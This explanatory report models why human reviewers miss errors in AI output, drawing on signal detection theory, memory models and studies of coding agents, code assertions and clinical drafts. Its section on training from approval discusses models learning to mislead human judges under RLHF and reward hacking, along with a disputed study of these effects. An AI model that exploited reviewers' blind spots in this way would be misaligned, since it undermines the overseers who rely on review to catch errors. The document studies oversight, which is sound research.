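# Why human reviewers miss errors in AI output: models of memory and attention

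## What human review of AI output involves, and how a miss is counted

In human review of AI output, people accept, correct or reject what an AI system has produced or proposes to do. A reviewer might rate a chatbot's answers, read model-written code before it goes into a product, compare a machine-written report with its sources, or approve the next action of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line). A miss is an erroneous output that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects or flags as wrong. Misses follow patterns, many of which psychologists had studied in pilots, baggage screeners and radiologists long before people supervised language models.

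### Two settings

Developers of language models have people judge the models' answers, then train the models towards the answers that people preferred. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, regards these judgements as a source of error. *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, lists limited attention among the reasons raters put systematic error into a training signal, along with cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and idiosyncratic prior beliefs. Random errors would partly cancel out over many thousands of ratings. But if raters keep accepting the same sort of wrong answer, such as a fluent one with an invented figure in the fourth paragraph, training rewards that sort of answer and the model produces more of it.

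When the AI is an agent, a miss can do harm sooner, because the reviewer's approval lets the agent act. AISI expects automated filters to check an agent's activity first, and a person to confirm any costly step that follows. Nearly everything that person sees may be fine, and they may not know the code under review. A single miss can then lead to a deleted database or a hole in a company's security. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers agents that do safety research, where an unnoticed error could make the safety assessment of a new system too optimistic, and its developers could then deploy a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims they never intended).

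Both settings depend on the reviewer's limited attention. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification that requires more expertise than the supervisor has. Attention and throughput belong together because AI systems produce ever more behaviour to monitor, while the number of hours a person can concentrate does not increase.

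### A review in four steps

To catch an error, a reviewer must decide to check the output against evidence, look at the evidence that matters, recognise the error, and then act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar framework for human oversight, in which signs of trouble must be available to the overseer, who must then notice them, interpret them correctly and be able to intervene. The paper describes monitoring as an ongoing activity, but many reviewers of AI output can click "accept" without reading, so the decision to check needs its own step.

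Suppose that a reviewer faces 1,000 erroneous outputs. The probabilities below are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier steps went well.

| Step | Probability of success | Errors lost at this step | Errors still in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to check | 0.60 | 400 | 600 |
| Looks at the evidence that matters | 0.70 | 180 | 420 |
| Recognises the error | 0.80 | 84 | 336 |
| Acts on it | 0.95 | 17 | 319 |

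The product 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95 is 0.319, so this reviewer catches 32% of the errors and misses 68%. No step on its own looks that bad. More than half of the misses happen before the reviewer has looked at anything, which affects what is worth fixing: perfect recognition would raise the catch rate only to 40%, whereas raising the first probability from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 48%. (Other starting values would give another order of priorities.)

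The multiplication is exact only if all four figures describe the same reviewers and the same errors. Combining a checking rate from one study with a recognition rate from another can give a badly wrong result, because people probably check the outputs that already look odd, and odd-looking errors are easier to recognise. The figure in the first row may well be much lower for silent errors, which cause no failed test or warning and don't look odd.

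Evidence on the last step, acting on a recognised error, is thinner than it seems. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos and reports a study in which 12 experts rated 12 videos, then saw the system's scores and explanations and could revise their ratings. Some of the scores were deliberately wrong by at least two points. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of these planted errors but revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI's score was right. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But these experts had recorded their own ratings before they saw the AI's, and leaving a sound rating alone is a good response to a wrong suggestion, so the low revision rate is weak evidence of a failure to act.

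The requirements for acting give better reasons to keep the fourth step. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, willingness and the effort of intervening, and they point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, with which an overseer can see a problem but not prevent it.

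### Signal detection theory

The four steps leave out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected every output would have no misses but would be useless, because they would also reject the correct ones. Signal detection theory accounts for both kinds of mistake. Psychologists adopted it to study how people perceive faint signals, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

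An output is either wrong or correct, and the reviewer either rejects or accepts it, which makes four outcomes. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit. Accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a correct output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. (Textbooks call this last outcome a "correct rejection", since their observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. For a reviewer with an "accept" button the name is hopelessly confusing.)

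Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks, on a scale from "looks fine" to "looks wrong". Correct outputs vary on this scale, since sound code may look suspicious if it uses an unfamiliar library, for example. Their impressions form a bell curve, or normal distribution. Wrong outputs form a second bell curve closer to the "looks wrong" end. The curves overlap, and there the reviewer cannot tell with certainty whether an output is wrong or correct.

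Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point on the line beyond which the reviewer rejects, measured from halfway between the peaks. A reviewer with a high criterion needs a lot of evidence of error before rejecting, and so misses more errors and raises fewer false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look, and c as where the overseer draws the line between them.

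The formulas follow from the picture. Put the halfway point at zero, so that the curve for correct outputs peaks at −d′/2 and the curve for wrong outputs at +d′/2, and give both a standard deviation of 1. The hit rate is the part of the right-hand curve that lies beyond c, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the left-hand curve that lies beyond c:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

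Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and so misses the other 16% of errors. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), which is also 16%.

Two other reviewers might each miss half of all errors, but for different reasons. The first has d′ = 2 and c = 1, and wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs. The second has d′ = 1 and c = 0.5, and wrongly rejects 16%. Being more suspicious would fix much of the first reviewer's problem, since with c at zero that person would catch 84% of errors. With c at zero, the second reviewer would catch only 69% and would wrongly reject 31% of correct outputs. The second reviewer needs better evidence or more skill at reading it.

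*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) criticizes research on sustained attention for relying too much on the hit rate alone. Hits fall both when a reviewer's sensitivity drops and when the reviewer becomes more reluctant to reject, but false alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second. If false alarms were already near zero, they have no room to fall, so the two changes can't be told apart. The paper's examples are laboratory tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to reviews of AI output.

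A reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors it catches, doesn't show how often it rejects correct work. Chen and colleagues had five language models accept or reject an assistant's recommendations, and varied how much detail the assistant gave about its own checks. The evidence against each planted error was always in view. Together, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But as the accounts became more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Anyone who counted only caught errors would have rated that model nearly perfect. People may respond quite differently to such accounts, so the experiment is relevant to how reviews are scored but is weak evidence about human reviewers.

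Researchers run the formulas backwards to get from observed behaviour to the two numbers. They need outputs whose correctness they already know (probes), a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate FA. As *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, sets out:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z is the inverse of Φ. In the *EduPanel* study the experts caught 44% of planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10% on correct AI scores. That works out at a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion they would have caught about 71%, at the price of false alarms on about 29% of correct scores. The value of c deserves some suspicion, however. The experts gave graded ratings of agreement, and the researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a catch. A more generous cut-off would have produced a lower c from exactly the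 same ratings.

A reviewer's measured d′ and c also reflect failures earlier in the review. Suppose a reviewer has d′ = 2 and c = 0 when judging the relevant evidence but, as in the table above, reaches it for only 42% of outputs (0.6 × 0.7), right or wrong alike, and accepts the rest. Their overall hit rate is 35% and their false-alarm rate is 7%. The backward formulas convert these rates to a d′ of 1.1 and a c of 0.9. A mediocre judge who is very reluctant to reject would have the same values, but this reviewer judges well and without bias when they see the evidence. Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot distinguish the two reviewers, though a record of what each opened and read might.

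### Complacency, automation bias and missing expertise

Two older terms describe why people fail to look. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely because it has seemed reliable, which mostly makes a reviewer less likely to check at all. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation against other evidence, or without looking for any, so it can also cause a miss later, when the contrary evidence is already on the screen.

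The concepts of automation complacency and automation bias come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they no longer practise. During the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and others measured complacency in simulated flight tasks, while Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced automation bias as a separate concept. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both lines of work together in "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010). They argued that the two phenomena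 overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both experts and novices show them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, now names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should remain aware of.

Reviewers also miss some errors because they are unable to judge the output, however hard they look. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe this problem for people who give feedback to systems that surpass them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the same point about research tasks that are hard to supervise, where human approval does not indicate correctness. The *EduPanel* study contains a small example, with the roles of human and machine reversed. The AI system noticed that a video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, but all 12 experts had accepted the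 explanation as essentially correct. One of them remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it, so a reminder to concentrate would not have helped that expert.

One rough way to tell the causes of a miss apart is to give the reviewer plenty of time, point at the relevant evidence and ask again. If the reviewer then sees the error, the earlier miss probably came from memory or attention. If not, the reviewer can barely distinguish the error from correct output even with full attention (d′ is close to zero), and no model of memory or attention will explain the miss. *EduPanel* applied a similar check in advance by discarding planted errors that an expert could not have verified from the video. The experts still let 56% of the remaining errors pass.

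## Which AI errors reviewers miss

Reviewers miss some errors because they lack the knowledge to recognise them, and more attention would not help. But they also miss many errors they could have recognised, and how many they miss depends partly on the evidence needed to find them. Suppose an AI system writes a quarterly sales report from a company's spreadsheets. Four kinds of evidence could reveal a mistake in it.

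| What exposes the error | Example | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A visible failure | A chart shows an error message instead of data | Look at the page |
| An internal contradiction | The regional figures don't add up to the stated total | Compare two parts of the report |
| A comparison with a source | The figure for March differs from the one in the spreadsheet | Open the spreadsheet and find the right cell |
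| Noticing that something is absent | The report leaves out a large refund | Know that the refund belongs there |

A reviewer's tools can change the class of an error. A script that checks the March figure against the spreadsheet would turn a wrong figure into a visible failure, and a checklist with a line for refunds would turn the omission into a comparison. Without such tools, any error below the first row can be silent.

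Researchers have measured these classes of error very unevenly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle plausible but false answers from AI systems, and none of those studies varied the kind of content. If every question in an experiment is medical, for instance, the results can't show whether people check medical claims more carefully than dates or prices. So there is no clear ranking of wrong figures, invented citations and false claims in fluent prose by how often reviewers miss them. The detection rates below come from studies with different participants, tasks and definitions of a miss.

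### Silent defects in an agent's code

The most detailed comparison of silent and visible errors comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills build small features with a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. Each participant did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote correct code once, code with a silent defect once and code that visibly failed once, in an order that varied between participants. Before handing in a feature, participants had to run a set of automatic checks and pass them. The silent defects passed these checks, while the visible failures produced a failed check with a comment beside it pointing out the problem. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

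Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%), or 39% overall. They readily spotted the visible failures, but they had little choice, since they couldn't move on until the checks passed. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how often people find silent defects, but not of how often they would notice a failed check they could ignore.

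| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request in the file instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
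| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

All six defects belong to the same class, since a participant could expose each of them by comparing the code's behaviour with the task's requirements. Yet the catch rates run from 8% to 75%. One possible reason is that the billing task was explicitly about refunds, which suggests a test with a refund in it, whereas the scheduling defect appears only if someone thinks to test two classes that meet at exactly the same minute. The researchers had piloted the tasks but did not expect this spread. The 39% catch rate is not a general rate for silent defects, because another six defects could have given quite a different number.

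Participants' confidence ratings did not help identify which defects they had missed. Of the 43 silent defects that participants failed to resolve, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones. Participants then saw how their first three solutions had performed, but the means in the second round were still close, at 4.22 and 3.94. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked better. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. These ratings are useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves higher were not more thorough than others. Eye movements and heart rate, recorded with smart glasses and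 a watch, gave no reliable sign of a miss.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't by itself show that slower reviewers catch more.

### Where the checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 silent-defect cases to the point where it ended. Their counts can replace the invented probabilities in the four-step table.

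| Step | Cases lost at this step | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to check | 6 | 65 of 71 (92%) |
| Looks at the evidence that matters | 28 | 37 of 65 (57%) |
| Recognises the error | 5 | 32 of 37 (86%) |
| Acts on it | 4 | 28 of 32 (88%) |

In the six cases in the top row, participants relied on the compulsory checks alone. Of the 28 cases in the next row, 23 involved only generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In the other five, participants tested a reasonable risk that was unrelated to the defect. On the billing task, for example, testing a cancelled charge would have been sensible but would not have revealed the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero. Five times, a participant had the revealing result on the screen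 but did not understand what it meant. Four times, a participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Almost everyone checked something, and most of the misses came from checking the wrong thing. If every check had reached the relevant evidence, and the later steps had gone as well as they did for the reviewers whose checks did reach it, the catch rate would have been about 69% instead of 39%. Perfect recognition would have raised it only to 46%. The first row may overstate how often reviewers check outside a study, because these people knew they were in one and had only one task to finish. A reviewer with forty approvals to get through in a morning might well skip the check.

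The second round supports the idea that how well people check matters more than whether they check. Participants did some extra checking in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. They also produced revealing evidence more often (57% against 42%), though that rise could be due to chance once the difficulty of the tasks is taken into account. By the second round, many of them had learned that code could pass every check and still be wrong. One said the results had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round figure of 28% is probably the better guide for a reviewer who isn't expecting traps.

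A recent failure might also put people on guard. In interviews before the experiment, one user recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. One possible explanation is that participants' memory of the failure faded.

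However, the evidence for this order effect is thin. Only six people had a correct task in between. If the warning had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate among participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure, but it was only 9%. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, because the paper gives an overall catch rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but 12 and 1 add up to 13. In a group of eleven, a single case changes the catch rate by about nine percentage points. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive rather than conclusive.

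The experiment has other limits. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and two thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, presumably a far higher share than programmers see at work. More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The researchers also didn't count how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so readers can't calculate d′ from the results.

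### Contradictions and comparisons with a source

An internal contradiction ought to be easier to catch than a silent defect in code, because all the evidence is in front of the reviewer. Blanchard and colleagues provide some indirect support, reporting that people relied less on wrong chatbot answers when the answers contained noticeable inconsistencies. People also relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, whereas explanations could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. But inconsistencies described as "noticeable" were already likely to be noticed, and a drop in reliance doesn't show how often people noticed them. There still seems to be no good measure of how often people detect contradictions in AI output.

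The data are much better for comparisons with a source. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Each participant judged ten assertions written by language models. The source, shown beside each assertion, was the function it described and a short text on what that function should do. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct and 49% of the wrong ones as wrong.

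Treating the rejection of a wrong assertion as a hit gives a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. That works out at a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33. The programmers leaned somewhat towards accepting, but with a neutral criterion they would still have caught only 62% of the wrong assertions, and would have rejected 38% of the correct ones. Mostly they had trouble telling the two apart. Kaufman and Murali suggest two explanations, a bias towards accepting AI-written material and the greater effort of showing that a logical statement is wrong. The low d′ fits the second better than the first. (These are averages over many people and functions, so the two numbers are a rough summary of the group and describe no individual.)

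One of the wrong assertions was for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion skipped pairs of equal numbers, even though the distance between them is zero. Only 18% of the programmers who saw it called it wrong. For another function, which deals with brackets, 82% rejected the wrong assertion, but 82% also rejected the correct one, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that they spotted the error.

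Programmers did better when they could compare an assertion with the description clause by clause. They were more likely to be right about assertions that checked a value's type or stated a simple numerical equality, and somewhat less likely to be right about "if this, then that" statements. In a follow-up, ten people thought aloud as they worked, and those who suspected an error often confirmed it by working out an example on which the assertion would fail. Programmers in the main study took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Again, their confidence was around 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 whether they were right or wrong. Unlike in the coding-agent experiment, experience made no detectable difference. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models, so current models may make different kinds of mistakes.

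Doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients miss even more errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care physicians handled 18 drafts, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal adequately with each error, and they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reported in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

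These figures imply that in roughly a quarter of the cases, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. Edits to a draft are therefore weak evidence that anyone checked its facts, much as rerunning an example was weak evidence of real testing in the coding study.

### Invented citations and fluent claims

An invented citation is about the easiest error to expose, since a search for the title will usually show whether the work exists, but it is hard to spot by appearance. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that academic references follow rigid templates, which language models can easily copy. An early study by Walters and Wilder, described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), checked 636 references supplied by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were made up, often with the names of real authors attached to titles that did not exist. A reader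 who recognises the author may feel reassured and skip the search.

Another study in the same account, by Linardon and colleagues, examined GPT-4o's references on mental health. For less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, about 28% to 29% of the references were invented, compared with 6% for major depression. Reviewers are probably least able to spot invented references on the less familiar topics, where such references are most common.

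Some invented citations get past expert readers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported them in papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Peer reviewers don't necessarily open every reference, so they may have missed these because they didn't check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched four large collections of papers for references that matched no known publication. Misprints and obscure sources also produce unmatched references, so the researchers subtracted the rate from before language models. This is a sound way to estimate how many invented citations survive, but calculating a miss rate would also require knowing how many were removed by authors and referees before publication, and there is no record of that.

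False claims in fluent prose don't come with a title that reviewers can search for. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and false answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. In one experiment they review, people choosing between cars found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. Readers can also miss a wrong word in a statement although they know the correct version, which psychologists call a semantic illusion.

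### Omissions

To notice an omission, a reviewer has to remember the missing item or find it in a source. *For the Record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, warns that this may make omissions particularly hard to identify. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. That success may not extend to omissions, because a misheard word often makes a sentence read strangely, while a missing sentence leaves the rest of the note reading normally.

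In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. They reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information, so physicians can notice omissions. But this doesn't show that omissions are easier to notice than inventions, because the number of errors people report depends on both how many there are and how easy they are to see. If the summaries contained 100 omissions and 10 inventions, and the physicians noticed 20% of the omissions and 90% of the inventions, they would report 20 omissions and 9 inventions. Developers can learn from the study that omissions are common, but not what share of them the physicians missed.

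The patient-message study also doesn't show whether omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. Its four bad drafts were about equally hard to catch, but four drafts are far too few to rule out a difference. The clearest figures come from *Cross-Context Review* (2026), in which AI reviewers found 40% to 50% of factual errors but only 13% to 20% of omissions. Whether human reviewers show a gap of the same size is an open question.

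The evidence is better on what makes an omission easier to find. In the assertion study, 75% of the programmers who saw a particular wrong assertion rejected it. The assertion left out a requirement, mentioned in the description beside it, that three numbers all be integers. Participants in the follow-up went through the clauses and saw that one had no counterpart. Because they had a complete list, they could find the gap by comparison instead of having to remember what should be there.

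An explanation that leaves something out can do harm even if the thing it explains is fine. In the same study, some assertions came with a comment that omitted one of their conditions. Programmers judged 54% of these assertions correctly, compared with 63% of assertions without comments, though Kaufman and Murali treat this difference as anecdotal. There is firmer evidence that the incomplete comments raised programmers' confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25, without making them more accurate.

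### What training on human approval leaves behind

Developers who train a model on reviewers' verdicts also train it on the reviewers' misses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that if training favours work that looks correct to human judges, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those humans don't catch, and that further training could make them increasingly hard to spot.

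Suppose that 50 of 100 errors are wrong totals and 50 are missing caveats, and that reviewers catch 90% of the wrong totals and 30% of the missing caveats. Review removes 60 errors and reduces both kinds, but it leaves 5 wrong totals and 35 missing caveats, so the harder kind goes from half of the errors to 88%. If equally skilled reviewers then check the remaining 40, they will catch 15 on average, or 38%, compared with 60% in the first review. They will seem less careful, but their catch rate is lower because the remaining errors are harder to catch.

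Each pass multiplies the ratio of hard errors to easy ones by 0.7/0.1, or 7. If the developers train a new model on the approved outputs, and it makes the two kinds of error in the same 7-to-1 ratio, another round of review would raise the ratio to 49 to 1. Hard errors would then make up 98% of those remaining.

This conclusion assumes, among other things, that reviewers keep missing the same kinds of error. If they missed 40% of all errors at random, the errors would stay evenly split after any number of rounds of review. The example also doesn't show whether the total number of errors rises or falls, only how the mix changes. A model that learns from approval may become more accurate overall, and its remaining errors could be harder to see but few enough that everyone is better off.

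The argument also assumes that nothing else catches the errors reviewers miss. In most fields, later experiments or failures in use expose old mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts this, but argues that in AI safety research this evidence might come too late. One could also object that human scientists write for the approval of referees. The paper answers that AI-generated research is optimised more heavily for approval, which is plausible, but it does not measure how much more.

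Besides selection, the paper gives another reason to expect more misses, which is that AI agents may make mistakes a human colleague wouldn't, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. That mistake is easy to correct once someone sees it. The paper also concedes that people can catch many of the errors in current AI research fairly easily, and its argument is mainly about harder tasks in the future.

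For a while there seemed to be direct experimental support. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model towards answers that people approve of. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF the model was no better at the tasks, but people were more inclined to believe it. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. (The paper calls these acceptances "false positives". In the terms used here they are misses.)

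Later work has cast serious doubt on that result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They corrected the problems for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, but they describe their counter-evidence as partial, so the question is still open. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that training on approval makes a model's errors harder for people to see, so for now the selection argument rests on its logic and on the large differences in how often people catch different errors.

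## How the AI's past record changes whether people check

A reviewer who has accepted fifty correct answers in a row might not check the next one. They may have forgotten what the AI's last mistake was like, or they may remember it well but think another check isn't worth the time. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their coding-agent experiment described both reasons. One said that when they were really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another skipped checks knowingly and called it "more of a discipline problem". A reminder of past errors could help someone who has forgotten them, but probably not someone who has considered them and decided to skip the check.

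### A past error as a fading memory

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational) is a general theory of human thinking that runs as software, and psychologists have used it in about a thousand publications. In ACT-R each memory, such as "the AI got a date wrong", has an activation, which determines how readily it comes to mind. Every time a person meets or recalls the fact, a new trace forms, and all the traces fade. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, give the formula:

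B = ln(Σ tᵢ^−d)

Here tᵢ is the time since the person's i-th encounter with the fact, and d sets how fast the traces fade. *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (Brasoveanu, 2015) gives 0.5 as the usual value of d. At that value, a trace's strength is one over the square root of its age, so most of the fading happens early.

Random noise pushes the activation up or down from moment to moment, and the person recalls the memory if the total exceeds a threshold, τ. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021), in *SpeedyIBL*, use noise of the form s × ln((1 − ξ)/ξ), where s sets its size and ξ is a random number between 0 and 1. A little algebra shows that the total exceeds τ whenever ξ is smaller than the expression below. Since ξ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the same expression is the probability of recall:

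P(recall) = 1/(1 + exp(−(B − τ)/s))

Suppose a reviewer has seen one or two AI errors, time is measured in outputs reviewed, and d = 0.5, τ = −0.5 and s = 0.4.

| Errors the reviewer has seen | Activation | Probability of recall |
|---|---|---|
| One, 1 output ago | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| One, 4 outputs ago | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| One, 9 outputs ago | −1.10 | 0.18 |
| Two, 4 and 9 outputs ago | −0.18 | 0.69 |

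The last row shows how much repetition helps. Recall also slows as activation falls. In ACT-R, the error from nine outputs ago takes three times as long to recall as the fresh one, so a reviewer who approves outputs within a second or two might click before remembering it. The values of τ and s are illustrative, and a higher threshold would lower every probability in the table.

### From memories to a decision

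Remembering an error doesn't yet settle whether to check. Instance-based learning theory, which Cleotilde Gonzalez and others have developed since the early 2000s, adds the missing step. A person stores each past case as a situation, an action and its outcome. When a new case comes up, they retrieve old ones by how recent, how frequent and how similar they are, so an error in a tax calculation comes to mind more easily before another tax calculation than before a travel plan. They then blend the outcomes into an expected value for each option:

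V = Σ Pᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the outcome of a past case and Pᵢ is its share of the retrieval. Nguyen and colleagues compute that share by comparing the case's activation with those of its rivals. The person picks the option with the highest V.

Suppose a reviewer has checked the last five outputs and found an error in one. Each check took 3 minutes, and finding the error saved 60, for a net gain of 57. The plain average is a gain of 9 minutes per check. But with the same d and s as before, and leaving out the momentary noise, what the reviewer does next depends on when the error turned up. If it was in the latest check, it gets 19% of the weight and checking seems to gain 8.7 minutes. If it was in the earliest, it gets 4% of the weight and checking seems to lose 0.7 minutes, so the reviewer skips the next check.

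In this example, the theory predicts that the reviewer will check intermittently rather than stop for good. Memories of the recent clean checks fade proportionally faster than the memory of the older error, so after two skipped outputs the value of checking rises back above zero.

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) applied a version of instance-based learning to people working with AI. Participants predicted an AI's decisions from a few facts about each case, with or without an explanation of how the AI decided. Several said aloud that they were recalling similar earlier cases, and the memory models matched people's predictions better than standard machine-learning models did. Predicting an AI's decisions is a different task from deciding whether to check its work, so applying the theory to reviewers is still an extrapolation.

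### Why rare errors count for too little

If 2% of an AI's outputs are wrong, 55% of reviewers will see no errors in their first 30 outputs (0.98³⁰ = 0.545). The other 45% will see 1.3 errors on average, which looks like an error rate of 4.4%. The average impression across all reviewers is correct, but most think the AI is better than it is and the rest think it is much worse. These figures assume reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 74% will notice none in their first 30 outputs.

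In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev published an experiment comparing people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them from experience, by drawing samples. One choice was between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and about two thirds of the people who read the odds chose it. Fewer than a third of those who drew samples did. Reviewers face the same kind of choice, because checking always takes a little effort but can prevent a rare, serious error.

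Researchers disagree about why experience has this effect. Small samples often contain no rare events, and Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains most of the effect. But Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave later draws more weight than earlier ones, as the memory account predicts. Telling reviewers the AI's true error rate should fix the problem if sampling error is the only cause, but it may not if people also discount errors they have seen.

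Research on automated aids seems to suggest the opposite. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expected it to be flawless and are surprised by each error. Both findings can be true, because reviewers may give too much weight to an error they have just seen and too little to one they saw last week or never noticed.

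### What people learn from an AI's record

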